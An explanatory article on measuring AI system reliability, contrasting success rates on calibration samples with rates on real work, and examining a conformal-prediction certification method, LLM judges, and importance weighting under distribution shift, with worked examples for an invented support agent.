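# Reliability measured on a calibration sample and reliability on real work

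## What is measured on a sample and what is wanted in use

The reliability of an AI system is the proportion of tasks it gets right in real use. Nobody can observe that proportion before release, so developers and buyers estimate it from a test. They collect some tasks, run the system on them, have a person or a program check the answers, and divide the number of correct answers by the number of tasks. The result is usually a single percentage, which they use to decide whether to deploy the system, how much of its work to leave to human staff, and which of two suppliers to pay.

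The *calibration sample* is the set of tasks with checked answers used to measure a system's success rate. It can also be used to set a threshold, such as the confidence level below which the system hands a request to a person. A buyer wants to know the success rate on the *real work distribution*, meaning the tasks the system is given in use, with each type counted as often as it occurs. The two rates agree, apart from chance, if the sample was drawn at random from the real work, but they can differ greatly if it came from somewhere else.

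Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a check that uses a calibration sample of only 50 to 100 random items. The system answers each item several times, software groups the answers that mean the same, and a person marks the most frequent answer right or wrong. The *reliability level* is the number of items whose most frequent answer is right, divided by the sample size plus one (the added one is part of a statistical guarantee covered in the next section). GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, reached 89.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. Both figures can be correct because Mouzouni defines accuracy as an average over a stated distribution of questions, and the average changes with the distribution, so a firm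 that wants the model for support tickets can learn fairly little from either figure.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a related distinction for benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compare models. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance on the wider population of questions like them. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population, so two models that differ clearly on the benchmark may not differ clearly on the population. Generalized accuracy is still not the same as accuracy in use, because the population reflects what the benchmark's builders thought worth asking rather than what, for example, a help desk's customers ask.

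*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a service meets its requirements, without failure, in future use under stated conditions. The paper treats reliability as a property of a system together with a group of users, so two firms can run the same model and have different failure rates.

### Coverage and calibration, two senses each

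*Set coverage* is the probability that, when a system returns several candidate answers, at least one is acceptable. If a support agent offers three draft replies and at least one is acceptable in 95 of 100 cases, its set coverage is 95%. *Task coverage* is the share of real work whose task types appear in the test set. If billing questions make up a fifth of the work and the test set has none, its task coverage is at most 80%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% coverage, meaning set coverage, based on a test that left out half of what customers ask.

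Covering every task does not ensure that a sample matches anyone's actual use, because coverage takes no account of how often each task occurs. Zhao makes this point about benchmarks that aim for a representative spread of tasks.

*Calibration* has a common technical sense unrelated to calibration samples. *Calibration of confidence* is the match between the confidence a system reports and how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. A system with well-calibrated confidence can still be unreliable. If it reports 60% confidence in every answer and 60% of its answers are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but four in ten answers are wrong. Mouzouni distinguishes the two senses. Older methods adjust a model's confidence scores to fit observed frequencies, whereas Mouzouni's procedure uses the calibration sample to set how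 many candidate answers the system must return.

### Share times rate

Take an invented customer-support agent that answers written requests for an online shop. The owner checks it on 500 past requests of four types.

| Task type | Items in sample | Successes | Success rate | Share of sample | Share of live requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 300 | 294 | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| Returns | 150 | 144 | 96% | 30% | 30% |
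| Billing disputes | 45 | 36 | 80% | 9% | 20% |
| Account recovery | 5 | 2 | 40% | 1% | 10% |
| All | 500 | 476 | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |

The owner reports 476 successes in 500 requests, or 95.2%. But if those requests came from an archive of tickets that staff had closed within a day, they would include a larger share of simple questions than live traffic does.

Overall reliability is the sum, over task types, of each type's share of the work times the success rate on that type. With shares *w* and rates *r* for *K* types:

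R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

With the sample's shares, overall reliability is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.952. With the live shares, it is 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.880. The agent is the same, but its reliability is 7.2 points lower on live work because the share of order status, where it almost never fails, is 20 points smaller, while the share of billing disputes is 11 points larger and that of account recovery is 9 points larger.

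The mix of work affects a model's overall success rate to the extent that its success rates differ between types of work. If they are similar, changing the mix has fairly little effect. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on two reading-comprehension sets: BoolQ, with yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. It then assumed three mixes of work, with RACE-H making up 10%, 51.7% and 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 90.9% right on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, so weighting its plain accuracies by each mix gives about 87%, 72% and 59%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 90% and 84%, moves only from about 89% to 85% over the same range.

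GPT-4o's reported accuracy of 55.2% on RACE-H does not fit the paper's text, which elsewhere ranks it second of four models on that dataset, because the other three score above 80%. The arithmetic works for any pair of rates, but the size of the swing for GPT-4o deserves some caution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based the middle mix, 51.7%, on the relative sizes of the two datasets, and they warn that such a proxy is unsuitable for real deployments. Anyone who pools test sets and reports one average also weights them by size, usually without giving that warning.

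The gap grows over a run of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, assuming the tasks are drawn independently from the mix. The support agent gets through ten requests without a failure 61% of the time if its success rate per request is 95.2%, but 28% of the time if it is 88.0%.

All this depends on dividing tasks sensibly into types. A *task type* is a group of tasks alike enough to share one success rate for the purpose at hand. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) is stricter, requiring that types not overlap and that the tasks within each be interchangeable in difficulty. The assessor therefore divides tasks by features that predict difficulty, such as the kind of task or the evidence available for an answer. If live billing disputes are harder than those in the archive, or customers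 word them differently, neither the 80% nor the 88.0% carries over. Wording alone can change accuracy greatly. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

The 88.0% is also more sensitive to a single result than the 95.2%, because its account-recovery rate comes from only five items. If the agent had succeeded on three of them instead of two, the sample figure would be 0.2 points higher and the live figure 2 points higher.

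### The operational profile

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called the list of task types with their frequencies the *operational profile*, "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". His standard example was Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Its profile, shown on a training slide (Musa, 1999), starts with answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager (probability 0.18), the same calls unanswered (0.17) and fax calls (0.15). The probabilities across the whole profile sum to one.

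The profile then decides what to test. In an article for testers, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa put fax calls at a slightly higher 17% and accordingly gave them 85 of 500 test cases. If the schedule cuts testing short, the operations people use most have had the most attention. There is a further advantage for measurement. When the test follows the profile, the plain proportion of successes already estimates reliability in use. The support agent's owner would have drawn 200 order-status requests, 150 returns, 100 billing disputes and 50 account recoveries, and at the same success rates would have counted 440 successes, which is 88%. (This is not always the best way to spend 500 checks, as the section on combining samples explains.)

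How often faults cause failures matters more than how many faults there are. Zhao cites an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, which found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

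Musa thought that finding the frequencies was seldom a serious obstacle. The business side of a company often holds usage data that its engineers have never seen, an earlier release may supply some, and a new product normally has a business case that includes estimates. He held that even a profile with errors is far better than none. The article gives no measurements to support this, and in the support example, how much an error matters depends on where it falls. Moving one percentage point of traffic from order status to returns changes overall reliability by 0.02 points, while moving it to account recovery changes reliability by 0.58 points.

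Free text also lacks the countable list of operations that telephone software has. Zhao's profile for a language-model service may have to cover users' intents, languages, expertise and conversation histories, as well as the documents the system retrieves. Deployment records are incomplete, privacy limits what a firm can keep, and some important groups of tasks may have few examples. The resulting profile will be rougher than Musa's.

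### A task type the sample never contained

In a 1999 National Academies volume, the US National Research Council gave the general rule for software testing that testers should characterise the population of uses before studying it, including infrequent and exceptional cases, each at its true frequency. Samples often don't meet this standard. Suppose the shop launched a product after the owner drew the sample, and 5% of live requests now concern that product, while the four older types share the remaining 95% in the same proportions as before.

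The older types then contribute 0.95 × 0.880 = 0.836. The new type contributes between 0, if the agent always fails on it, and 0.05, if it never does. Live reliability is therefore between 83.6% and 88.6%, and the sample cannot narrow that range. In general, if a share *u* of the work is of unseen types and the system succeeds on the rest at rate *R*, overall reliability is between (1 − *u*)*R* and (1 − *u*)*R* + *u*.

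The range is as wide as the unseen share, so another 5,000 checks on order status would leave it at five points. Reweighting, which means recomputing the average with live shares in place of sample shares, does not help because there is no success rate for the unseen share to weight. Zhao states that no such correction can replace observations from regions that the test excluded. The owner has to test the agent on the new product or send those requests to staff instead.

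The owner also has to know that 5% of requests are of a type missing from the sample, and can find this out from live traffic. The missing type suggests that the sample was not drawn at random from current traffic, because 500 requests drawn that way would have less than a one in 100 billion chance of missing a type that makes up 5% of it.

### What a failure costs

Every figure so far counts all failures equally. In 1,000 live requests of the four original types, the agent fails 120 times: 8 on order status, 12 on returns, 40 on billing disputes and 60 on account recovery. A customer given a wrong delivery date will probably check again the next day. Locking a customer out of an account, or letting a stranger in, is much worse. The success rate would still be 88.0% if all 120 failures were wrong delivery dates.

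Musa allowed for this by setting how often each operation is tested according to how critical it is as well as how often it is used. Zhao would keep the severity of each failure visible, so that an awkward phrase, an unresolved request and materially wrong advice do not count equally. In Zhao's example of a support service for billing disputes, the acceptance rule covers only failures at or above a set severity, including giving wrong billing guidance and disclosing private account details. To apply such a rule, the shop would need a separate rate for serious failures, and for account recovery it would have to calculate that rate from five checked requests.

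## How a reliability figure with a statistical guarantee is computed

Checking 50 answers and dividing the number correct by 50 gives a success rate, but no indication of how far to trust it. Mouzouni also reports a single percentage, but adds a guarantee from *conformal prediction*. This branch of statistics uses errors on checked items to decide how many candidate answers a system must return so that an acceptable one is among them with a chosen probability. The guarantee covers an average over many samples of checked items, although a buyer has only one such sample.

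### From repeated answers to a reliability level

In full, Mouzouni's procedure has six steps.

1. The tester puts each question to the system several times, with enough randomness switched on for the answers to vary. Mouzouni used ten answers per question.
2. Software groups the answers that mean the same, so that "42", "42.0" and "forty-two" count as one. A short program can do this for numbers and multiple-choice letters, while free text needs a measure of similarity or a second language model.
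3. The software ranks the groups by how often they came up and breaks ties at random.
4. A person checks the calibration sample.
5. Each checked question gets a score, which is the rank of the acceptable answer: 1 if it was the most frequent, 2 if it came second, and infinity if the system never produced it.
6. The tester chooses a target for set coverage, such as 90%, sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest, and reads off the score in position *k*, where *k* is the target times *n* + 1, rounded up. This score is the *conformal quantile*. It is the number of answers the system must return to each later question.

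Suppose the owner of the support agent checks 50 requests. The acceptable answer ranks first on 47 of them and second on two, and on one request the agent never produces it. For a target of 90%, *k* is 0.90 × 51 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. The 46th lowest score is 1, so one draft reply is enough. For a target of 95%, *k* is 49 and the 49th lowest score is 2, so the agent must return two draft replies. For 99%, *k* is 51, but there are only 50 scores, so a sample of this size can't support that target however good the agent is.

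Mouzouni computes the reliability level by reversing step 6, fixing the list at one answer and finding the highest target for which one answer is enough. Here that target is 47/51, or 92.2%.

This figure applies to the most frequent of ten answers. If a system gets a request right six times in ten, its most frequent answer will usually be right, but a customer who receives a single reply has a 40% chance of getting a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's single answers were right 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the most frequent of ten. Repetition helps only when the right answer is the most likely one, and otherwise makes the wrong answer look more certain.

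### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires one assumption about the data, *exchangeability*, which means that the checked questions and the next question could swap places without changing their joint probability. Drawing all of them at random from the same traffic satisfies this assumption.

When the next request's score is sorted together with the 50 existing scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions, because nothing distinguishes that request from the others. Its chance of being among the lowest 46 is therefore 46/51, or 90.2%. In that case, its score is no higher than the threshold from step 6, so the list includes an acceptable answer. The "plus one" in *n* + 1 counts the next request. The argument assumes nothing about the system, so it also works for a system that is usually wrong, though such a system has to return longer lists.

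Rounding *k* up raises set coverage above the target by less than 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 2 percentage points for 50 items and 0.2 points for 500. This upper limit holds only if no two scores are equal. Mouzouni's scores are whole numbers, mostly 1, so ties are common. According to the proof, ties can only raise coverage, but a later theorem gives the upper limit without the condition. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 reached a set coverage of 95.6%, which is 5.6 points above the 90% target, while the limit would allow only 0.2. Omitting the condition understates how high coverage can be, but the guarantee that coverage is at least the target still holds.

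### Results on five public benchmarks

Mouzouni ran GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, MMLU and three other public sets: HumanEval (programming problems), TruthfulQA (open questions about common misconceptions) and a film-recommendation task from the BigBench collection. Each set supplied up to 500 calibration questions and up to 500 test questions. Two smaller GPT-4.1 models took GSM8K and MMLU, and two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small, took those two and TruthfulQA. Answer keys, test programs and, for TruthfulQA, a model judge did the marking in place of human reviewers. GPT-4.1's results were:

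| Benchmark | Calibration items | Reliability level | Top answer right (test items) | Set coverage, target 90% | Model judge's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| GSM8K | 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| MMLU | 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 96.2% |
| Film recommendation | 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| HumanEval | 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% | 70.7% | 91.5% |

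Set coverage missed the 90% target on three of the five benchmarks. Mouzouni attributes this to questions the model could not solve. On HumanEval, the model failed all 20 attempts at 26.8% of the problems. Such questions have infinite scores, and once they make up more than a tenth of the sample, the threshold for a 90% target should also be infinite, so no list is long enough. The experiments used lists of two answers instead, because the threshold could not exceed the number of different answers observed. Mouzouni accepts that the method gives no guarantee at 90% on these three benchmarks, but points out that set coverage was above 96% among the questions the model could solve. A firm can't make much use of that figure, because it does not know in advance which requests its system can solve.

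The HumanEval figure also needs some care because the software grouped the programs only by whether they passed tests. All the failures counted as one answer, however different they were, so the top answer was right only if about half or more of the ten programs passed. A "list of two answers" here means one working program and one broken one.

Mouzouni states that within each family of models, less capable models have lower reliability levels. But on GSM8K, the mid-sized GPT-4.1-mini had a level of 96.0%, compared with 94.6% for the full GPT-4.1. The difference is seven questions in 500, and mini's lead disappears on the test questions, where it scored 95.4% and the full model scored 95.6%.

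Small differences matter most near a pass mark. GPT-4.1-nano's 89.8% on GSM8K corresponds to 450 right answers out of 500, and 451 would have raised it to just over 90%. When Mouzouni randomly redivided the questions 100 times, one answer was enough to meet the 90% target in 82 of the divisions.

### Two incompatible figures for MMLU

The 83.8% set coverage on MMLU conflicts with two later analyses in the same paper. One repeats the calibration over 100 random splits and gives 97.9%, and the other compares scoring methods and gives 98.0%. All three use the same model, target, sample sizes and threshold of two answers. The standard deviation across the splits was only half a percentage point, so chance does not explain the difference.

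The higher figures also contradict the finding that GPT-4.1 never produced an acceptable answer on 15.2% of the MMLU test questions, which caps its set coverage at 84.8%. Similarly, GPT-4.1-nano never produced one on 26.2% of the questions, yet the later analyses put its coverage at about 94%. The later analyses may have left out the unsolved questions, which would turn GPT-4.1's 83.8% into 98.8%, but Mouzouni does not explain the difference. The reliability level of 83.4% evidently includes the unsolved questions, because without them it would have been around 94%.

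### What one sample can support

The theorem applies when the tester fixes the target before seeing the sample and then uses the sample to set the length of the list. To compute the reliability level, the tester instead fixes the list at one answer and uses the sample to set the target. Mouzouni nevertheless calls the reliability level a lower bound on how often the top answer will be right. Cohorte AI, the company where Mouzouni works, makes a similar claim in *TrustGate*, the front page for free software that implements the method. The page tells users that the top answer "is correct for at least 94.6% of questions".

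On average, the level is slightly below the true rate. If the top answer is right at a true rate *p*, the expected number of right answers in a sample of *n* items is *np*, so the expected level is *np*/(*n* + 1). The level from a single sample can be above or below *p*. If a system's top answer is right exactly 90% of the time, its level in a random sample of 50 exceeds 90% whenever it gets 46 or more right, which happens 43% of the time. With 500 items, the level is usually closer to 90% but still exceeds it nearly half the time. An ordinary lower bound at 95% confidence would exceed the true rate in at most 5% of samples.

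In the published results, the reliability level is higher than the test accuracy of the top answer, by 3.6 points on MMLU and 5.3 points on HumanEval. Mouzouni puts the largest possible gap at 1/(*n* + 1), which would be 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.2 on HumanEval. Gaps of the observed size are not unusual between two random samples of a few hundred questions, as on MMLU, or of 82, as on HumanEval.

With 47 right out of 50, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is about 83% to 99%. Its lower end is the true rate at which 47 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 47 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. An owner who requires 90% would deploy the agent because its level is 92.2%, but the same 50 checks are also consistent with a true rate of 85%. With 470 right out of 500, the level is 93.8% and the interval narrows to about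 92% to 96%, all of it above the required 90%.

The reliability level is a slightly cautious estimate of accuracy and, like any other estimate, should be reported with an interval. Dividing by *n* + 1 instead of *n* lowers the figure for 47 out of 50 by less than two percentage points, while chance can move it by ten.

### No failures observed

Reliability is easy to overestimate when a sample contains no errors. The download page for Cohorte AI's *theaios-trustgate* software shows an example result with a reliability level of 98.0%, no errors and the status "PASS". The figure is consistent with 50 correct answers out of 50, since 50/(50 + 1) is 98.0%.

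If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* checks without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*. After *n* checks with no failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 50 such checks, this limit is 6% (5.8% when solved exactly), three times the 2% failure rate that the level of 98.0% suggests.

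Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 100 takes 299 checks with no failures, and showing that they are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The shop in the earlier example had only five checked requests for account recovery. Even if the agent had handled all five correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 45% under the exact formula (the 3/*n* approximation is too rough for so few checks).

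Both the interval and the rule of three account only for chance. They assume that the tester drew the requests independently and at random from the real work, and that the marking was correct.

### When a model marks the answers

Human checking is slow, so many developers have a language model judge the answers. If the judge makes systematic errors, a larger sample doesn't remove them. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right, and the judge accepts every right answer but also half the wrong ones. As the sample grows, the measured success rate will approach 95% instead of 90%.

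The baseline judge in Mouzouni was GPT-4.1, which read the first answer to each question and scored it, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. On HumanEval, it could not run the programs and could only assess whether they looked right. Its figure was 91.5%, compared with 64.6% for the top answer when the tests were run. Mouzouni calls the judge's figure artificially high and excludes HumanEval from the comparisons between the two methods.

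Some of that gap may come from error in the 64.6% figure rather than from the judge. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% with a plain prompt and 84.8% with the worst of 27 prompts on HumanEval+, which has the same kind of problems with far more tests for each. That run used one answer per problem with randomness turned off and covered all 164 problems, while Mouzouni tested on 82. Even so, 64.6% is surprisingly low for a set with easier tests, and its 95% interval reaches only 74%. Mouzouni's software may have failed to extract or run some correct programs, though neither paper establishes this. The case shows that a judge unable to run code can't be relied on for code, but the 27-point gap can't be taken as the size of the judge's error.

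On MMLU, single answers were right 78.8% of the time, and the judge's figure was 96.2%. If that figure is the share of answers the judge accepted, as the description of the baseline implies, the judge accepted wrong answers on at least 17% of the questions. Mouzouni interprets the same figure as showing that the judge outperformed the conformal method on a task with clear right answers.

Asking the judge again does not help much if it makes the same mistake each time. On the film-recommendation task, a majority vote of ten judge calls gave 72.8%, compared with 73.6% for a single call.

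Using a model as the judge can also bias the reliability level itself. For TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 decided which answers were correct, including its own, so its level of 96.8% is the rate at which it marked its own answers correct. Mouzouni acknowledges that a model may favour its own answers and, as a check, points to Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small, two models from other companies whose set coverage was also high under the same judge. But coverage calculated from the judge's labels can't reveal errors in those labels. The other two models had reliability levels of about 85% on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1 may be better at these questions, or the judge may be more lenient with its answers, and only human marking of some of the answers would distinguish these explanations.

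Mouzouni also argues that 19 calibration items are enough to beat a judge whose bias is 5 points, because the rounding slack in the theorem is then 1/(19 + 1), or 0.05. This leaves out the chance variation in so small a sample. With 18 right out of 19, the level is 90%, but the exact interval runs from 74% to 99.9%.

### How the software's documentation differs

A firm that uses TrustGate may get a different figure from the one in the paper. Cohorte AI's *Concepts*, which explains the method to users, gives Mouzouni's formula but miscalculates an example with 49 right answers out of 50. It uses 49/(49 + 1), or 98.0%, where the formula gives 49/51, or 96.1%.

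Cohorte AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* and *API Reference* define the level differently, as the highest target that set coverage meets on a separate batch of test questions. With the default targets, the level can only be 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 99%. It may also apply to a list of several answers, whereas Mouzouni's level always applies to one. For the published results for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, this definition would give 95%, but that level would apply to lists of at least two answers. On MMLU, none of the five targets would be met, because the top answer alone was right on 79.8% of the test questions, just under the lowest target, and longer lists could not exceed 84.8%.

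The advice on sample size also differs. The paper recommends 50 to 100 quick checks. Cohorte AI sets a minimum of 100 questions, half for calibration and half for testing, and recommends 500 or more. The software's default is 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. The larger numbers are much closer to what the intervals above require.

In the paper's introduction, reviewers mark only the top answer. This is enough to compute the reliability level, but it does not give the rank of the acceptable answer when the top one is wrong. Cohorte AI's *Human Calibration* has the reviewer choose from all the candidate answers, shown in random order and without their frequencies, so that the system's ranking doesn't influence the choice. It estimates that reviewing 50 items takes ten minutes.

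The same guide leaves questions out of the saved file when the reviewer picks "none of these", although elsewhere it gives them an infinite score. If the software then skips them as unmarked, the figure leaves out the worst failures. If 45 of 50 questions have a correct top answer, two have an acceptable answer in second place and three have no acceptable answer, the level should be 45/51, or 88.2%. Leaving out those three questions would raise it to 45/48, or 93.8%.

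Cohorte AI offers a mode in which a firm asks its system once per request and the software attaches the certified reliability level to the reply. That level was measured on the most frequent of several answers, so it will often be too high for a single reply, as in the GSM8K results.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even with correct marking and a large sample, the guarantee is a *marginal guarantee*, which means it holds on average over all tasks. The shop's archive sample, with 476 right out of 500, would give a level of 95.0% if those were the agent's most frequent answers. The agent could still have a success rate of 40% on account recovery, because account recovery was 1% of the sample. Mouzouni lists this first among the method's limits and notes that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual question without further assumptions, a result discussed in the next section.

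The guarantee also stops holding when exchangeability fails. Updating the model between calibration and use breaks exchangeability, because the calibration scores came from the old system. Changing the settings does too. Mouzouni treats the reliability level as a property of a model together with its configuration, and GPT-5 mini, run without its extended reasoning, did worse than GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks. Mouzouni proposes running the updated system on the same calibration questions again, which takes little extra work once the answers are on file. This doesn't correct for changes in what customers ask. When those changes are mild, Mouzouni refers to weighted versions of the method.

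Hand-picked questions break exchangeability from the start. Cohorte AI suggests taking questions from production logs, which it describes as the most representative source, from standard benchmarks, or from a language model prompted to write realistic ones. If a model writes the questions, the guarantee applies to further questions that the model would write.

Public benchmarks also suffer from *contamination*, the presence of their questions, and perhaps the answers, in the model's training data. All five of Mouzouni's benchmarks are public, and the paper does not measure how much of them the models had seen. Suppose a model has seen half of a benchmark and gets 99% of that half right, but only 80% of the rest. Its level will be about 89%. The guarantee remains valid for further questions from the same benchmark, since the model has seen half of those too. But if a firm's own requests are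 as hard as the unseen half, the model's success rate on them will be 80%. Mouzouni accepts that levels from contaminated benchmarks would not transfer and advises firms to calibrate on questions from their own domain.

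## What theory says when the sample and the real work differ

A reliability level is guaranteed only if the checked tasks and the future tasks are exchangeable. *Distribution shift*, which is any difference between the distribution the sample came from and the distribution of real work, breaks that condition. What a firm can do about it depends on what has changed.

| Difference | Example at the shop | What can correct the figure |
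|---|---|---|
| The mix of known tasks | Account recovery is 1% of the sample and 10% of live requests | The live share of each type, with no new checked answers |
| The right answer to a task | The shop shortens its return period | Checked answers from after the change |
| A task type missing from the sample | Customers ask about a new product | Checked answers on that type |

A log of live requests without checked answers will show a change in the mix of tasks and usually a new type of task, but not a change in the right answers. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, customers keep sending the same questions in the same words, but some of the agent's old replies become wrong.

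### Weighting the sample to match the work

When only the mix has changed, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, the owner can correct the figure by *importance weighting*. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of request *x* where the sample came from, *q*(*x*) its probability in live traffic, and *r*(*x*) the chance that the agent gets it right. Live reliability is then

R = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × r(x)

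The right-hand side is an average over the sample's distribution, with each request weighted by *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). So the owner can estimate live reliability by adding up the weights of the requests the agent got right and dividing by the total weight.

| Task type | Items | Weight per item | Total weight | Weight of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 300 | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 200 | 196 |
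| Returns | 150 | 0.30/0.30 = 1.00 | 150 | 144 |
| Billing disputes | 45 | 0.20/0.09 = 2.22 | 100 | 80 |
| Account recovery | 5 | 0.10/0.01 = 10.00 | 50 | 20 |
| All | 500 | | 500 | 440 |

The result is 440/500, or 88.0%, the same as the live figure calculated earlier from shares and rates.

The derivation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent is as good at a given request in live traffic as in the sample, because the derivation uses the same *r*(*x*) for both. The second is that the sample could have contained every live request, because the derivation divides by *p*(*x*), which is zero for any request the sample could never have contained. *KMM-CP* (2026), a method for estimating the weights, still requires that the relation between task and answer stay the same and that the sample could have contained every live task.

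If live billing disputes are harder than those in the archive, the first assumption fails and weighting by type does not remove the bias. Weighting by finer features, such as the amount in dispute, would help only if those features predict difficulty and the archive contains some of the harder cases.

### What the correction costs

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few items now count for a lot. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the shop, this is 500²/1,005.6, or about 249. The five account-recovery requests contribute half of the denominator and represent a tenth of live traffic.

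Even 249 is too high, because the formula uses only the weights, and here the largest weights fall on the types where the agent's results vary most. Adding up the sampling error type by type gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either side of 88.0%, about what 160 random live requests would give. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from account recovery, where the agent succeeded in two of five attempts. The exact interval for that type's success rate runs from 5% to 85%, and that range alone could move the overall figure between 84.5% and 92.5%.

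The owner's new estimate is therefore less precise than the old one, but it measures reliability on the real work instead of on the sample. This is usually an improvement, though a firm that reports 88.0% alongside "500 checked requests" overstates the precision of its estimate.

### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies the same weights to the conformal guarantee. The ordinary procedure gives each of the *n* checked scores a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) and places the remaining 1/(*n* + 1) at infinity to stand for the next task. The weighted version makes each score's probability proportional to its item's weight, and the probability at infinity proportional to the next task's weight.

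A hypothetical pile of 501 requests shows why this works. It holds 500 requests from the archive and one from live traffic, with no record of which is which. Without a shift, each request is equally likely to be the live one. With the shop's shift, an account-recovery request is 15 times as likely to be the live one as an order-status request, because their weights are 10 and 0.67. The probability that the live request has a given score is therefore proportional to the total weight of the requests with that score, so a threshold that leaves out no more than 10% of the weighted probability will fail on no more than 10% of live requests.

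Suppose again that the 476 successes were the agent's most frequent answers. Without weighting, a single draft reply reaches 476/501, or 95.0%, which meets a 90% target. With weighting, it reaches 440/500.67, or 87.9%, when the next request is about order status, and 440/510, or 86.3%, when it is about account recovery. Both are below the target, so the agent has to return longer lists of drafts.

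Sometimes no list is long enough to meet the target. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the threshold becomes infinite exactly when the checked items together hold less probability than the target. For an account-recovery request, the shop's 500 items hold 500/510, or 98.0%, of the probability after weighting, so they can't support a 99% target, though they could before weighting.

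Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, predicting a range meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. They created a shift by resampling the test data to favour certain conditions, and repeated this over 5,000 random splits. Average coverage was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, but it then varied more from split to split, about as much as when they cut an unshifted sample down to the effective sample size.

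The true weights were known in that experiment, but a firm may not know them. Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell sample tasks from live ones, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the tasks. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a request a 91% chance of being live, the odds are about 10 to 1, so the request gets a weight of about 10. Average coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%, but the data had only five features. In about 2% of cases, one type of classifier gave a 100% probability that a point came from the shifted set, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 99%. The cap keeps the weights finite, but the sample still provides little information about requests unlike any in it.

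### How far coverage can fall

Weighting requires the firm to know how the mix has changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dropped that requirement and derived a limit on the coverage lost under any shift:

loss ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here the tester fixes each weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 in advance. The term *dᵢ* is the *total variation distance* between the distribution of the data and its distribution after checked item *i* and the next task swap places. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Under exchangeability every *dᵢ* is zero, so there is no loss, whatever the weights.

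The distance between the shop's archive mix and its live mix is 0.20, because order status is 20 points more common in the archive and no other grouping of request types differs by more. If requests are independent and the distance between single requests is *t*, each *dᵢ* is at most 2*t* − *t*², which is 0.36 here. With equal weights, the guaranteed rate would then be only 54% for a 90% target, although the agent's success rate fell by 7.2 points.

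A tighter version of the bound compares the distributions of the scores, so it excludes changes that don't affect the agent's performance. If the only scores are right and wrong, the distance is 0.072 and coverage could fall by up to about 14 points. But calculating that distance requires the agent's live success rate, which is what the owner was trying to find. The bound explains what makes coverage fall but is much less useful for certifying a level of coverage.

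The bound is more practical when a firm keeps checking answers over time. Barber and colleagues suggest giving older items less weight, for instance by counting each item 0.99 times as much as the next newer one. Suppose the shop changes its return policy and nothing else changes. The bound allows a loss of 37 points after 100 checked requests under the new policy, and 5 points after 300. The drawback is that the record is never worth more than about 200 equally weighted items, however long it grows.

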